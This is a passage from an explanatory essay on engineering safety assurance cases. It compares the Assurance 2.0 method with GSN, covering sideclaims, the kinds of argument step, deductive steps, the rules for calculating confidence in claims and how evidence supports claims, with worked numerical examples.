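  =  (NOT sideclaim  OR  NOT subclaims)  OR  parent
  =  NOT (sideclaim AND subclaims)  OR  parent
  =  (sideclaim AND subclaims) implies parent
```

Both formulas are false only when the sideclaim and all the subclaims are true and the parent claim is false. Unrealistic test cases can make the parent claim false while all three subclaims are true, but they are a fourth threat, so they also make the sideclaim false and both formulas remain true. A reviewer who discovers them should reject the sideclaim and can leave the rest of the step unchanged.

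Logically, then, the sideclaim is one more premise, and an author could draw it in a row with the others. It stands apart because it states when the warrant applies, as its name in earlier CAE work, "side-warrant", suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby call the distinction methodological rather than logical. They defend it by arguing that conditions on the warrant are often the main source of remaining doubt, so reviewers should examine them explicitly.

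The order of subclaims also matters. Rushby gives the example of a claim that x/y is greater than 3, which makes sense only if y is not zero (the condition missing from SCSC's equation). A reader needs that condition before the claim. As a compromise, Rushby lets a subclaim presuppose only those that come earlier in the same step. If each subclaim could presuppose all the others, two of them might rely on each other.

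Both formulas express only what the author asserts about the claims. The author must use the written justification in the argument node to persuade a reviewer that the assertion is correct. Rushby therefore criticizes the GSN practice of attaching claims about confidence to an inference. He thinks it is a mistake to treat a justification, which supplies a warrant, as the same kind of thing as a claim, which is true or false. The distinction seems less clear in practice, because a sideclaim is itself a claim about when an inference works.

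In the 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby use separate numbers for the subclaim, the sideclaim and the inference, and multiply them to get confidence in the parent claim. If an assessor is 80% confident in the subclaim, 90% confident in the sideclaim, and would pass on 95% of that confidence through the inference, the result is 68.4%. A weak sideclaim can cancel the benefit of additional support. In the example of unreachable code, 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis combine to 99.5% if the two methods are independent. With only 90% confidence in the sideclaim that they are diverse and independent enough, the result falls to about 89.5%, which is lower than the figure for testing alone. This seems too harsh, because the testing would still have some value if the two methods shared a weakness.

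### Five kinds of step, and a sixth

The permitted steps in Assurance 2.0 come from earlier work on CAE. In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) derived a set of standard blocks by analysing the structure of real cases. Bloomfield and Rushby restricted authors to five such blocks: concretion, substitution, decomposition, calculation and evidence incorporation. Each generally has a characteristic sideclaim.

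Concretion is the step that makes a vague claim precise. Rushby gives the example of replacing "the system is secure" with the claim that it is secure against specific threats. A suitable sideclaim would be that these are the threats that matter to the people relying on the system. This sideclaim should have careful support, because whoever writes the case chooses the threats and could make the rest of the case easier by leaving some out.

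A substitution exchanges a claim about one thing for a claim about another. In the United States, the maker of a medical device may argue from the device's substantial equivalence to a different device. The sideclaim is that the differences between the two do not affect the claim. A substitution can also keep the same object and change the property. In the unreachable code example, the step goes from the proportion of the program that the tests exercised to the absence of code that can never run. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a sideclaim that a reviewer can settle with a yes or a no, namely that the testers measured coverage on the executable code that the machine runs and not on the source code that programmers write.

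Decomposition, the kind of step in the electric light example, splits a claim into subclaims, one for each item in a list. The items can be physical parts, but Rushby's summary of Adelard's blocks also includes functions, operating modes, environments, configurations and phases of a system's life. An author can also divide the property being claimed, such as security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Rushby is surprised that hazards are missing, since they are one of the most common bases for organizing a safety argument, and suspects that Adelard counts them as part of the environment.

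The sideclaim of a decomposition has to establish both that the list of parts is complete and that the property carries over from the parts to the whole. A piece of software may generate no runtime errors if none of its components does, but an aircraft is not safe merely because its wheels, rudder and wings are, since safety also depends on how the parts work together. Similarly, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a case with two hazards needs at least three subclaims, one for each hazard alone and one for both at once. There might be a reason to add a fourth, in case a hazard recurs while the system is still dealing with its first occurrence.

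A calculation derives the parent claim from the subclaims. One example, which Rushby mentions, is the average time a computer takes to retrieve data. Suppose it finds 90% of the data in a fast store, in 1 millisecond, and fetches the rest from a slower one in 11 milliseconds. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11, or 2 milliseconds. The subclaims provide the three numbers, and the sideclaim would be that there is no third store and that the 90% figure will hold in service. A calculation may also be a proof that a computer has produced or checked.

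The boundary between calculation and decomposition is not always clear. Rushby describes a system that must respond within 10 milliseconds and does so because its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. He treats this as a decomposition, with assumptions about the timing of the mechanism that connects the subsystems, but adding the three times is also a calculation.

Evidence incorporation is the only one of the five that has evidence beneath it instead of subclaims. For example, an electrician's report might support the claim that the wiring's insulation measured above some required value. The sideclaim could be that the meter was in calibration. The supported claim reports little more than the measurement, so an author who wants to conclude that the wiring is OK usually adds a substitution above it.

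A typical case, read from the top, starts with concretions that make its general claims precise. Substitutions then move from abstract descriptions of the system to detailed ones, until the claims are close enough to something measurable that evidence can support them. Decompositions and calculations may appear at any level.

In October 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby described Assurance 2.0 as having "just 5 kinds" of block. Their December 2025 report lists six, adding the exact defeater, whose claim negates the claim it points to. It takes a single subclaim, as concretion and substitution do. An author can use it to support "the light is OK" by refuting "the light is not OK".

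### A short list or a free hand

A GSN author may write any approach in a strategy. Bloomfield and Rushby think this sort of freedom leaves authors with a "bewilderment of choice", and that a short list of kinds of step makes it clearer what each step has to achieve. The short list also helps with review, because someone can write down the likely objections to each kind in advance and check every instance for them. For decomposition, the obvious objections are that an item is missing or that the property does not carry over to the whole.

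GSN has its own way to deal with too much choice, a library of reusable patterns that usually cover a whole argument or a large part of one. Rushby values both approaches but finds the conditions for correct use much harder to state for a large pattern than for a single step. Proposed guidance for large patterns consists of critical questions that an author should consider before filling in the pattern.

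One of SCSC's examples shows what the restriction changes. The parent goal is that a system meets its required failure rate for some hazard. Beneath it is the strategy "Argument over product and process aspects of hazard analysis", followed by two goals: the failure rate is one per 100,000 hours, and the analysts followed a company standard. The diagram gives both goals the same role, although the second is a reason to trust the analysis behind the first, not a part of meeting the failure rate. An Assurance 2.0 author looking for a fitting block would probably make the failure rate the subclaim and the company standard a sideclaim. A reviewer would then be more likely to ask whether following the standard is enough to make the analysis trustworthy.

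Bloomfield and Rushby go further and say that the strict requirements of Assurance 2.0 are intended to exclude most fallacies "by construction". Their software largely prevents a lower step from establishing a slightly different claim from the one a higher step uses, because both steps refer to the same node. This protection does not depend on limiting the kinds of step. Bloomfield and Netkachova are more cautious and say that their blocks "might" increase the precision of claims.

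Substitution also calls for caution because it is so broad. Bloomfield and Rushby define it as a step from a property of one model, or description of the system, to a property of another, and the two models may be the same. SCSC warns against a "leap of faith" in which the claim that the press is acceptably safe rests directly on a claim that a safety cage surrounds its motor, clutch and drive belts. This leap fits the definition, because both claims use the same model, the press, and the step goes from the property of having a cage to the property of being acceptably safe. An author could draw it in correct Assurance 2.0, and a reviewer would have to find the fault in the justification or the sideclaim. GSN does not require the author to write either, so the reviewer might have only the two claims and an arrow between them.

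The obligation to write down a reason and its conditions therefore seems more valuable than the exact number of kinds, though it adds nodes and text. Bloomfield and Rushby often put a substitution above a decomposition where one step could do both, and an author has to explain even the steps that every reader would find obvious. A GSN author who considers the extra work worthwhile can come close to the same result by drawing every strategy, attaching a justification to each, and stating the conditions as goals that need support, all of which SCSC permits but does not require.

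## Must the subclaims entail the parent claim?

An author who writes down the reason for an argument step must also decide how strong that reason has to be. A step is deductive if its subclaims entail the parent claim, meaning that the parent claim cannot be false while they are all true. It is inductive if the subclaims only make the parent claim likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to make every step deductive if they can. Other safety engineers expect most steps to remain inductive and ask authors to argue separately about how much confidence each one deserves.

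### Valid, sound and indefeasible

An argument in Assurance 2.0 is valid if each step relies on exactly the claims that the argument below it supports. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, reduce this to a check on the shape of the diagram. All the nodes must connect, there must be a single top claim, and every branch must end in evidence or an assumption. Software can perform this check without interpreting the text in the boxes.

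Textbooks usually define a valid argument as one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. The two definitions agree because Bloomfield and Rushby count each argument step as a premise. In the example of the electric light, one premise is the rule that the light is OK if the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. Anyone who accepts this rule and the three subclaims has to accept the conclusion, even if the rule is a bad one. Suppose that a circuit breaker has tripped:

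```
RULE        If the bulb, the switch and the wiring
            are OK, then the light is OK.              false
SUBCLAIMS   The bulb is OK.                            true
            The switch is OK.                          true
            The wiring is OK.                          true
PARENT      The light is OK.                           false
```

This argument is valid but unsound. A sound argument is valid and has premises that people can justifiably accept as true. Here the rule fails because its sideclaim, that only these three parts need considering, is false.

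A slightly different mistake would make the argument invalid. The electrician's certificate might support only the claim that the upstairs wiring is OK, while the step above relies on the claim that all the wiring is OK. If the author draws these as two claims, the structural check fails because they do not match. But if the author draws one box, "the wiring is OK", and puts the upstairs certificate beneath it, the diagram passes the check, and the mistake becomes a fault in soundness that a person has to find.

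People cannot know for certain that the premises of a safety case are true. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask for an indefeasible justification, one that no credible new information would overturn. They take the idea from epistemology and use it to decide when developers and assessors may stop work. Some doubts can remain if the people involved have identified them and are confident that they would not change the decision. This standard is demanding, and it is hard for a team to apply to its own work, because a team that has never thought of the circuit breaker could sincerely believe it had met the standard.

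### The case for deductive steps

Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach natural language deductivism. They interpret a finished assurance case as a proof in ordinary language, with premises that are "reasonable or plausible" where a mathematician's would be certain. The conclusion is then reasonable or plausible too. Their argument for deductive steps, put together from the report of 2022 and the paper of 2024, goes roughly like this:

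1. If the subclaims only suggest the parent claim, they could all be true while the parent claim is false.
2. Some further condition must then be missing. With this condition, M, added to the subclaims and the sideclaim, the step would be deductive.
3. The author has not stated M, probably because the author does not know what it is.
4. Reviewers cannot investigate a condition that nobody has stated, and a safety flaw may be hidden there.
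5. The author should therefore find M and add it to the step or, failing that, mark the place where something is missing.

For the speeding driver, M includes the condition that the road is public. Once the author writes this down as a sideclaim, someone can check it on a map.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe several ways to record the gap when the author cannot find M. The author can label the whole step inductive, attach a defeater to the part that seems weak, or add an unsupported subclaim reading "something missing here". Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the last two because they can show where the doubt lies. In a strict numerical assessment, all three give the parent claim a confidence of zero, which carries up to the top claim. Their software lets users override the zero so that they can still compare other parts of an unfinished case.

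The second premise of the argument seems the most open to challenge. There is always an M in a trivial sense, because an author can write "if the subclaims are true, so is the parent claim". This makes any step deductive but gives a reviewer no information. The list of exceptions can also be endless. The driver on the public road may be taking a patient to hospital in an ambulance, and an author who rules out emergency vehicles will soon find another exception. The obvious way to close the list is to add "and nothing else is unusual", but that does not identify any particular doubt.

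A sideclaim that the engineers have identified all the hazards has much the same form. Making the step deductive therefore only moves the uncertainty from an arrow to a box, where somebody has to support the claim. This is probably worth doing in a safety case, as long as the claim gives people something to investigate.

### Objections from philosophy and from practice

The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the term "natural language deductivism" as a criticism. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, she meant that this style does not adequately represent informal argument, such as the arguments people use in debate. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they are not concerned with informal argument in general. They think deductive validity suits assurance cases because the structured arguments in them should be indefeasible, and they have adopted Govier's label "with pride".

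This reply answers Govier's objection as they report it, which is about how people argue. One can consistently think that most everyday arguments are inductive and that people who write safety cases should meet a stricter standard. But the reply does not show that engineers can meet that standard.

There is some reason to doubt that subclaims can entail the parent claim. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues state in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011) that inductive arguments "typically dominate" safety cases, though they give no count. They also list many ways software testing can mislead. For example, the test cases may not capture the safety requirements, the test oracle may be faulty, or the testers may have tested the wrong version. An author could add a condition to the argument step ruling out each problem, but could hardly establish all the conditions with certainty.

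Extra conditions also take effort. In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) report from their experience at DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, that cases for complex systems easily become too rigorous and difficult to maintain. They attribute this mainly to the inclusion of work processes, project plans and system models in the argument. Still, adding a node to close every gap is likely to make the problem worse.

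Bloomfield and Rushby concede that some steps cannot credibly be deductive. They advise being "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", and recording the exceptions. Suppose engineers design a system to tolerate two faults, and past missions suggest this is enough. Nobody can prove that a third fault will never occur. The case's author can state the assumption that at most two faults will occur, and justify it from the historical record. Or the author can leave "more than two faults may occur" in the case as a residual risk, an unrefuted defeater that people accept because the risk is tolerable.

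After this concession, the two sides are closer than their terminology suggests. Both accept steps in which the subclaims do not guarantee the parent claim, and both want authors to write down the gap, but they still disagree about where to put it.

### Assurance claim points

Hawkins and colleagues treat support as a matter of degree. In an inductive step, the argument's author asserts that the probable truth of the subclaims is enough to establish that of the parent claim, and must explain why. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "assurance deficit" for any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence.

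Their complaint was that authors mixed two kinds of material in one argument, namely reasons why the system is safe and reasons to trust the argument. The result was often large and rambling, and weak points were easy to miss. They proposed separating the material into a safety argument, with claims only about the system and its hazards, and a confidence argument, with claims about such things as test plans and tools. They used the assurance claim point, GSN's small black square, to mark where part of the confidence argument applies. The example below simplifies theirs:

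```
        System is acceptably safe
                   |
                  [#] ACP1: why are these goals enough?
                   |
        Strategy: over all hazards ---[#]---> Hazard list
              /            \          ACP2: why trust
             /              \         this list?
     Hazard 1 is        Hazard 2 is
     mitigated          mitigated
          |
         [#] ACP3: why is this evidence good enough?
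          |
     Evidence about
     hazard 1
```

At each square, the author has to convince a sceptical reader that there are grounds for believing the link holds, that the author has identified the remaining deficits, and that these are too small to cause concern. If the evidence comes from stress tests, for example, the confidence argument covers whether such tests suit the claim and whether the testers followed the procedure. Looking for deficits can also lead to counter-evidence. If nobody has analysed a program's control flow, the author should consider how likely it is that doing so would reveal an infinite loop.

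SCSC lets an author put the confidence argument in a paragraph of text, in a goal in the same diagram or in a separate module. The author can also put the square on a node that refers to a document, for an argument about the document itself. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) proposes a similar marker, the operational claim point, to connect the design-time argument to one about safety in operation.

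Fenn and colleagues give the completeness of a hazard list as an example of what a confidence argument must show. In Assurance 2.0 this would be a sideclaim, and the parent claim would lack adequate support without it. SCSC's rules for claim points do not specify what happens to a goal if its confidence argument is weak. A reviewer could find that every box in the safety argument has support and miss the doubt about the hazard list because it is recorded in another module.

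The separation keeps the main argument short and leaves room for doubts that are hard to express as true-or-false conditions, such as doubts about how careful the testers were. But the sideclaim seems safer for a condition as important as a complete hazard list.

McGeorge and Glomsrud draw their cases in a modified form of GSN but think a special confidence argument is unnecessary. They expect a stated justification for each strategy. Anyone with justified confidence in this reason and in the subclaims automatically has it in the conclusion. This works well when a short reason is enough. When the reason needs evidence, a GSN author would need a claim point or another goal.

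### Multiplying confidence

Even when subclaims entail a parent claim, an assessor still has to judge how confident to be in the parent, because small doubts about the subclaims can add up. Suppose ten subclaims entail a parent claim, and an assessor gives each subclaim a subjective probability of 0.99, meaning the assessor thinks it is 99% likely to be true. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.99^10, or about 0.904.

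An assessor who does not know whether the subclaims are independent can add up the doubts, where doubt means 1 minus confidence. The probability that at least one of the ten subclaims is false cannot exceed the sum of their doubts, which is 10 × 0.01, or 0.10. Confidence that all ten are true is therefore at least 0.90. Neither calculation includes a sideclaim.

| Number of subclaims, each at 0.99 | Multiplication | Sum of doubts |
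|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | at least 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.366 | at least 0 |

With a hundred subclaims, the sum of doubts reaches 1, so the lower limit is zero and the assessor learns nothing from it. Confidence also falls with each level of a diagram. A step with three subclaims and a sideclaim, all at 0.99, gives the parent claim a confidence of 0.96. If four such steps support a fifth, the next parent claim gets 0.85. Two further levels reduce this to 0.53 and then 0.08.

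Bloomfield and Rushby once offered both rules as plausible estimates, but warned that the absolute numbers needed caution. In December 2025, they stopped recommending the rules for general use, saying that the calculated confidence in the top claim was always very low and depended little on the structure of the argument. Under multiplication, that confidence is just the product of the assessor's confidence in all the evidence and assumptions, regardless of the steps above them.

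The old rules could also penalise good practice. DO-178C, the guidance for software in commercial aircraft, lets developers of less critical software argue directly from the code to the high-level requirements. For more critical software, they must add low-level requirements in between. The smaller steps are meant to be more convincing, but they bring more evidence, and each additional item lowers the result because it is another number below 1 to multiply by. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore let assessors adjust the result by hand.

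Low confidence figures also limit how people can use the result. The probability that a system fails when it has to act equals the probability that it contains a critical fault, multiplied by the probability that it fails if it contains one. If an assurance case makes people 90% confident that there is no such fault, and they want an overall failure probability below 1 in 1,000, testers only have to show that a faulty system would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 occasions, which takes much less testing than showing 1 in 1,000 directly. The methods Bloomfield and Rushby describe for predicting long-run safety need a starting confidence above 0.9, and a case with a hundred subclaims at 0.99 falls far below that under either rule.

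### The replacement rules

Bloomfield and Rushby now begin with "concerns", the possible situations in which the parent claim would be false. The subclaims each eliminate some of these situations. Their combined effect depends on how they overlap, so an assessor has to know why the author used several subclaims before choosing a rule.

Diverse subclaims address the same concerns in independent ways, as testing and static analysis do for unreachable code, and the assessor multiplies the doubts. Partitioned subclaims each cover a separate area, such as one hazard or one operating condition, and the assessor averages the confidence figures, weighting each by its area's share of the concerns. A contained subclaim covers only concerns that another subclaim already covers, so the assessor takes the higher of the two confidence figures. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for arguments with contained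 subclaims, but taking the higher figure gives a cautious estimate when nobody can show that diverse subclaims are independent.

Cumulative subclaims depend on the ones before them. For example, people can respond to an attack in time only if they have detected it. The assessor should therefore still multiply the confidence in each subclaim, given that the earlier ones are true.

The table applies the rules to three subclaims with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, following Bloomfield and Rushby's own comparison.

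| Rule | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts (old) | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | at least 0.55 |
| Multiplication (old) | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Cumulative, with 0.89 and 0.95 for the later subclaims given the earlier ones | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Partitioned, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 |
| Contained | highest of the three | at least 0.9 |
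| Diverse | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 |

In every case the assessor then multiplies the result by confidence in the sideclaim. The remaining doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45% depending on the rule, so choosing the wrong rule could matter far more than a small error in the inputs. For subclaims with more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network. Someone has to design it by hand, because the assurance diagram does not contain the dependencies.

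Their worked example of a partitioned step concerns a system with two hazards. The assessor attributes 60% of the risk to the first hazard alone, 30% to the second alone and 10% to everything else, including both hazards at once. Confidence is 90%, 95% and 80% in the three subclaims, and 99% in the sideclaim that the three areas are separate and complete.

```
Hazard 1 alone      0.60 × 0.90  =  0.540
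Hazard 2 alone      0.30 × 0.95  =  0.285
Everything else     0.10 × 0.80  =  0.080
                                    -----
Weighted average                    0.905
Times the sideclaim (0.99)          0.896
```

Multiplying all four confidence figures would have given 0.677. The new result looks more reasonable, but what it measures is less clear. A weighted average is correct if exactly one of the three situations will arise and the parent claim is that the system will cope with it. If the parent claim is that the system controls all its hazards, 0.896 is too high, because all three subclaims must then be true, and the probability of that cannot exceed the weakest subclaim's 80%.

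For a claim about all the hazards, the figure seems to make more sense as the share of the risk that the argument has dealt with. That share may be useful to know, but an assessor should not use it in a formula that needs the probability that the system has no critical fault.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), written for NASA, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such techniques. They altered the inventors' own examples and, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, showed that all of the techniques could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the techniques were doing "double duty", having to detect unsound arguments as well as measure confidence. In Assurance 2.0, people first decide whether the argument is sound and calculate confidence only if it is. Bloomfield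 and Rushby rely heavily on this order in their reply of December 2025.

In one group of counterexamples, many strong subclaims mask a weak one. If nineteen subclaims have 99% confidence and one has 5%, the average is 94.3%, and an assessor looking only at the parent claim might accept it. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their new rules are not very sensitive to a single weak subclaim. They answer that nobody would judge the weak subclaim true, so the assessment would stop before anyone calculated an average.

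This works for a subclaim with 5% confidence but less well for one with 70%. Reviewers might accept the latter, since Bloomfield and Rushby do not fix the confidence at which a subclaim counts as true, and the average would then be 97.6%. They do say that a numerical assessment helps to find subclaims that are true but weakly supported, but to find them the assessor has to look at the individual figures as well as the total. The old multiplication rule, which Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend as a supplementary warning signal, would give 58% here.

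Graydon and Holloway also showed that an author can raise the average confidence by splitting a subclaim. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author replaces the stronger one with ten smaller ones at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, since partitions usually follow natural divisions and confidence should change when the subclaims do. If an author splits one test campaign into ten, for instance, each part provides less confidence than the whole.

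Their own weighted rule provides a better answer. If the two original subclaims each cover half the risk, the ten smaller ones each cover a twentieth, and the average stays at 72.5%. The trick works only if the assessor gives every subclaim the same weight.

Another counterexample concerns a hazard list, in a method by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues. Graydon and Holloway varied the confidence that the list was complete, with these results:

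| Confidence in the hazard list | Safety claim, Zhao and colleagues' method | Safety claim, 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.404% | 0.009%, if anyone calculated it |

Under the older method, being nearly certain that the list is incomplete barely affects confidence in safety. Under the new rules, completeness is a sideclaim, and multiplying by the confidence in it greatly reduces confidence in safety. Bloomfield and Rushby would also reject the argument in the last row as unsound before calculating anything. The reduced confidence is the most convincing part of their reply, because it comes from the rule itself and does not depend on reviewers catching the problem first.

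They agree with a further criticism, that techniques similar to multiplication react too strongly to one slightly weaker subclaim and to the number of subclaims. This is one reason they withdrew their old rule. The reply deals with the published counterexamples but does not resolve milder versions of the first one.

Graydon and Holloway also objected more broadly that they knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Proponents usually presented an example with a plausible answer instead of running a controlled experiment or studying historical cases. The objection still applies to Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 rules, because they defend them with derivations and worked examples. Showing whether claims scored at 0.95 turn out to be true more often than claims scored at 0.85 would require a record of past cases and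 how the systems performed.

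## Evidence nodes and what they can support

An evidence node refers to something outside the diagram, such as a test report or a fault analysis, and is not itself a claim. A GSN solution, drawn as a circle, contains only a noun phrase, such as SCSC's "Inspection Report", which cannot be true or false. The report may contain hundreds of statements, some of them wrong, but an author who adds the node has not yet asserted any of them.

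An evidence node supports nothing until the author connects it to a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby say that without this connection, engineers have only data. A log of 10,000 passed tests might support a claim that the software is reliable, or only a claim that the team followed its test plan, and readers cannot tell which from the log alone. SCSC calls the general problem "evidence without argument", where a certification authority receives a collection of safety reports with no explanation of what they demonstrate.

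One document can also support several claims. In SCSC's example, the claim about the failure rate rests on the conclusions of a fault tree analysis, and the claim about the company standard rests on the introduction of the same analysis. Each evidence node should therefore point to the relevant section, not to the whole document.

### What has to accompany a test result

Suppose a team reports that all 10,000 of its tests passed. A reviewer needs to know which tests the team ran, how the test oracle decided that an outcome was correct, and which version of the software was running. If the team tested last month's version, the results could all be accurate but apply to the wrong program. Bloomfield and Rushby call this information provenance, and they also include the version of the requirements, the test equipment, and the methods for generating tests and measuring coverage.

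An author could give each of these items its own evidence node. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a single package that someone reviews as a whole and then seals, for example with a cryptographic checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The seal shows that the results, the oracle and the software version still belong together, but not that they were correct when sealed.

Evidence assembly is the work of gathering data, combining them and attaching their provenance. Bloomfield and Rushby think it should happen outside the diagram, mainly because including it would make the diagram too large. Evidence that looks like one observation often combines many. For example, one objective in DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, is that "software load control is established". Its definition requires safeguards on the loading of every file of executable code or parameter data,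 so someone has to check each file. Drawing a node for every file and every test would make the argument hard to follow. SCSC likewise prefers one reference to "unit test results" where that is adequate.

This arrangement also makes changes easier to handle. When engineers rerun a few tests, they update the combined result, and the author reconsiders the argument only if that result has changed. The disadvantage is that the diagram hides some important questions. The check that every requirement has a test belongs to evidence assembly, and the diagram shows the same single node even if the team missed a dozen requirements. Somebody therefore has to review the assembly as well. Bloomfield and Rushby count it as part of the assurance case and expect assessors to examine some areas in depth.

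### Measured claims and useful claims

Evidence in an Assurance 2.0 case usually supports the argument in two steps. The first step, evidence incorporation, establishes a measured claim, which states what the evidence is. The second, usually a substitution, goes from there to a useful claim, which states what the evidence means for the case. The example of unreachable code looks like this:

```
USEFUL CLAIM      The software has no unreachable code
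                              ^
                              |
                        Substitution  <-----  SIDECLAIM
                              ^               Testers measured coverage
                              |               on the executable code
MEASURED CLAIM    Tests based on the requirements
                  achieved MC/DC coverage
                              ^
                              |
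                    Evidence incorporation
                              ^
                              |
EVIDENCE          Test results and their provenance
```

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is a demanding measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program. Roughly, the tests must produce both outcomes of every decision and show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. If a program starts a motor when the guard is closed and the button is down, the testers need one test where both conditions hold, one where only the guard is closed, and one where only the button is down.

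Unreachable code, such as debugging code that is disabled in operation, is hazardous because a fault may cause it to run, with unpredictable results. The upper step relies on the fact that any code the tests have run must be reachable, so unreachable code would leave a gap in the coverage. This works only for the version of the code on which the testers measured coverage. The sideclaim is needed because a compiler may add instructions that are not in the source code.

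The two steps can fail for different reasons. A faulty coverage tool would undermine the measured claim, while a mistake in the theory of testing would undermine the inference from that claim to the useful one. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby expect almost no doubt in the lower step and normally set the probability of the measured claim, given the evidence, at 1, because the claim should only describe the evidence.

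Most of the doubt is then in the upper step, and the amount varies greatly. Bloomfield and Rushby also pair the measured claim "we performed a requirements review" with the useful claim that the requirements correctly describe the desired behaviour. This step leaves much more doubt than the one from coverage to reachability, because reviewers can read every page carefully and still not notice that a requirement is missing.

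GSN allows an author to link evidence directly to a claim about the system. By drawing a link from a goal to a solution, the author asserts that the evidence is "sufficient to establish the truth of the claim", in SCSC's words. SCSC recommends that the goal directly above a solution state a property of the evidence item, which is close to a measured claim, but its factory press example doesn't follow this advice. An inspection report directly supports the goal "Design of press provides adequate protection features", and "adequate" is a judgement about the press. A measured claim might be that the inspector found a fixed guard over the drive belts, and the author would then have to argue that such a guard is adequate.

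A GSN author can draw these as two goals, one above the other, or attach an assurance claim point to the arrow and argue there that the evidence is good enough. Both are optional. If several solutions support one goal, the author asserts only that they are sufficient together, and SCSC warns that the contribution of each may become unclear. It recommends adding an intermediate goal for each solution. If the evidence is too weak and no more is available, the author should weaken the claim and check every higher claim that depends on it.

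### Wald's bullet holes

Bloomfield and Rushby use a famous story from the Second World War to show why the two claims should be separate. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where extra armour would do most to help its planes survive. It asked the Statistical Research Group in New York, whose members included the mathematician Abraham Wald. Examiners had counted the bullet holes in planes that returned from combat, with these results:

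| Section of plane | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Rest of plane | 1.8 |
| Fuselage | 1.73 |
| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Engine | 1.11 |

"Armour on the fuselage will best improve survival" is a useful claim. The measured claim beneath it would be something like "the fuselage is the part with the heaviest damage", since the fuselage has the most holes of the three named parts. An author who writes down both has to explain how a claim about damage supports one about survival, and may then notice that every plane in the data survived. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore change the measured claim to "the fuselage is the part of the plane that can survive heaviest damage". Planes with equally heavy damage to their engines presumably did not return, which makes the engines the better place for armour.

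The corrected claim, that engines are more vulnerable, still goes beyond the measurements. The examiners found only that the returning planes had 1.11 holes per square foot in the engines and 1.73 in the fuselage. The claim also needs a sideclaim that enemy fire hit all parts of the planes about equally. If gunners rarely hit the engines, the low figure would not be evidence that engines are more vulnerable.

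Wald knew this. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman quotes a later note in which W. Allen Wallis, another member of the group, says Wald assumed "on good evidence" that hits were uniformly distributed. Wallis also confirms that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most holes. The famous advice about the engines has less support. Casselman reports that Wald's surviving memoranda are technical papers on estimating vulnerability and do not recommend where to put armour.

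### How much the evidence adds

An assessor still has to judge whether the measured claim gives the useful claim enough support. Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation theory for this, which studies how far evidence supports a hypothesis. Let C be the useful claim and E the evidence. The assessor makes a personal judgement of four probabilities. P(C) is the probability of the claim before considering the evidence, and P(C|E) is its probability afterwards. P(E|C) is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, and P(E|not C) is the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

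P(C|E) seems the natural measure of success, but it may be high only because P(C) was high already. Confirmation measures try to isolate the contribution of the evidence. Two of them are:

```
Keynes(C,E)  =  log [ P(C|E) / P(C) ]

Good(C,E)    =  log [ P(E|C) / P(E|not C) ]
```

John Maynard Keynes's measure, from 1921, compares belief in the claim before and after the evidence. I. J. Good's measure, from his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, compares how well the claim and its negation predict the evidence. Both measures are positive when the evidence supports the claim, zero when it is irrelevant and negative when it counts against the claim.

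Suppose the claim is that the wiring of the electric light is OK, and the evidence is that it passed a test. The numbers in this table are invented, and the logarithms are to base 10.

| | Sensitive test | Crude test |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before the test | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that sound wiring passes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance that faulty wiring passes | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Confidence after the test | 90.5% | 90.5% |
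| Keynes's measure | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| Good's measure | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The confidence after each test follows from Bayes' rule:

```
Sensitive    (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10)  =  0.905
Crude        (0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.90)  =  0.905
```

The final confidence is the same in both cases, but only the sensitive test contributed much to it. The crude test raised confidence by half a percentage point, because faulty wiring would almost certainly have passed too. If the initial 90% came only from the electrician's good reputation, the evidence node beneath the claim gives it hardly any support.

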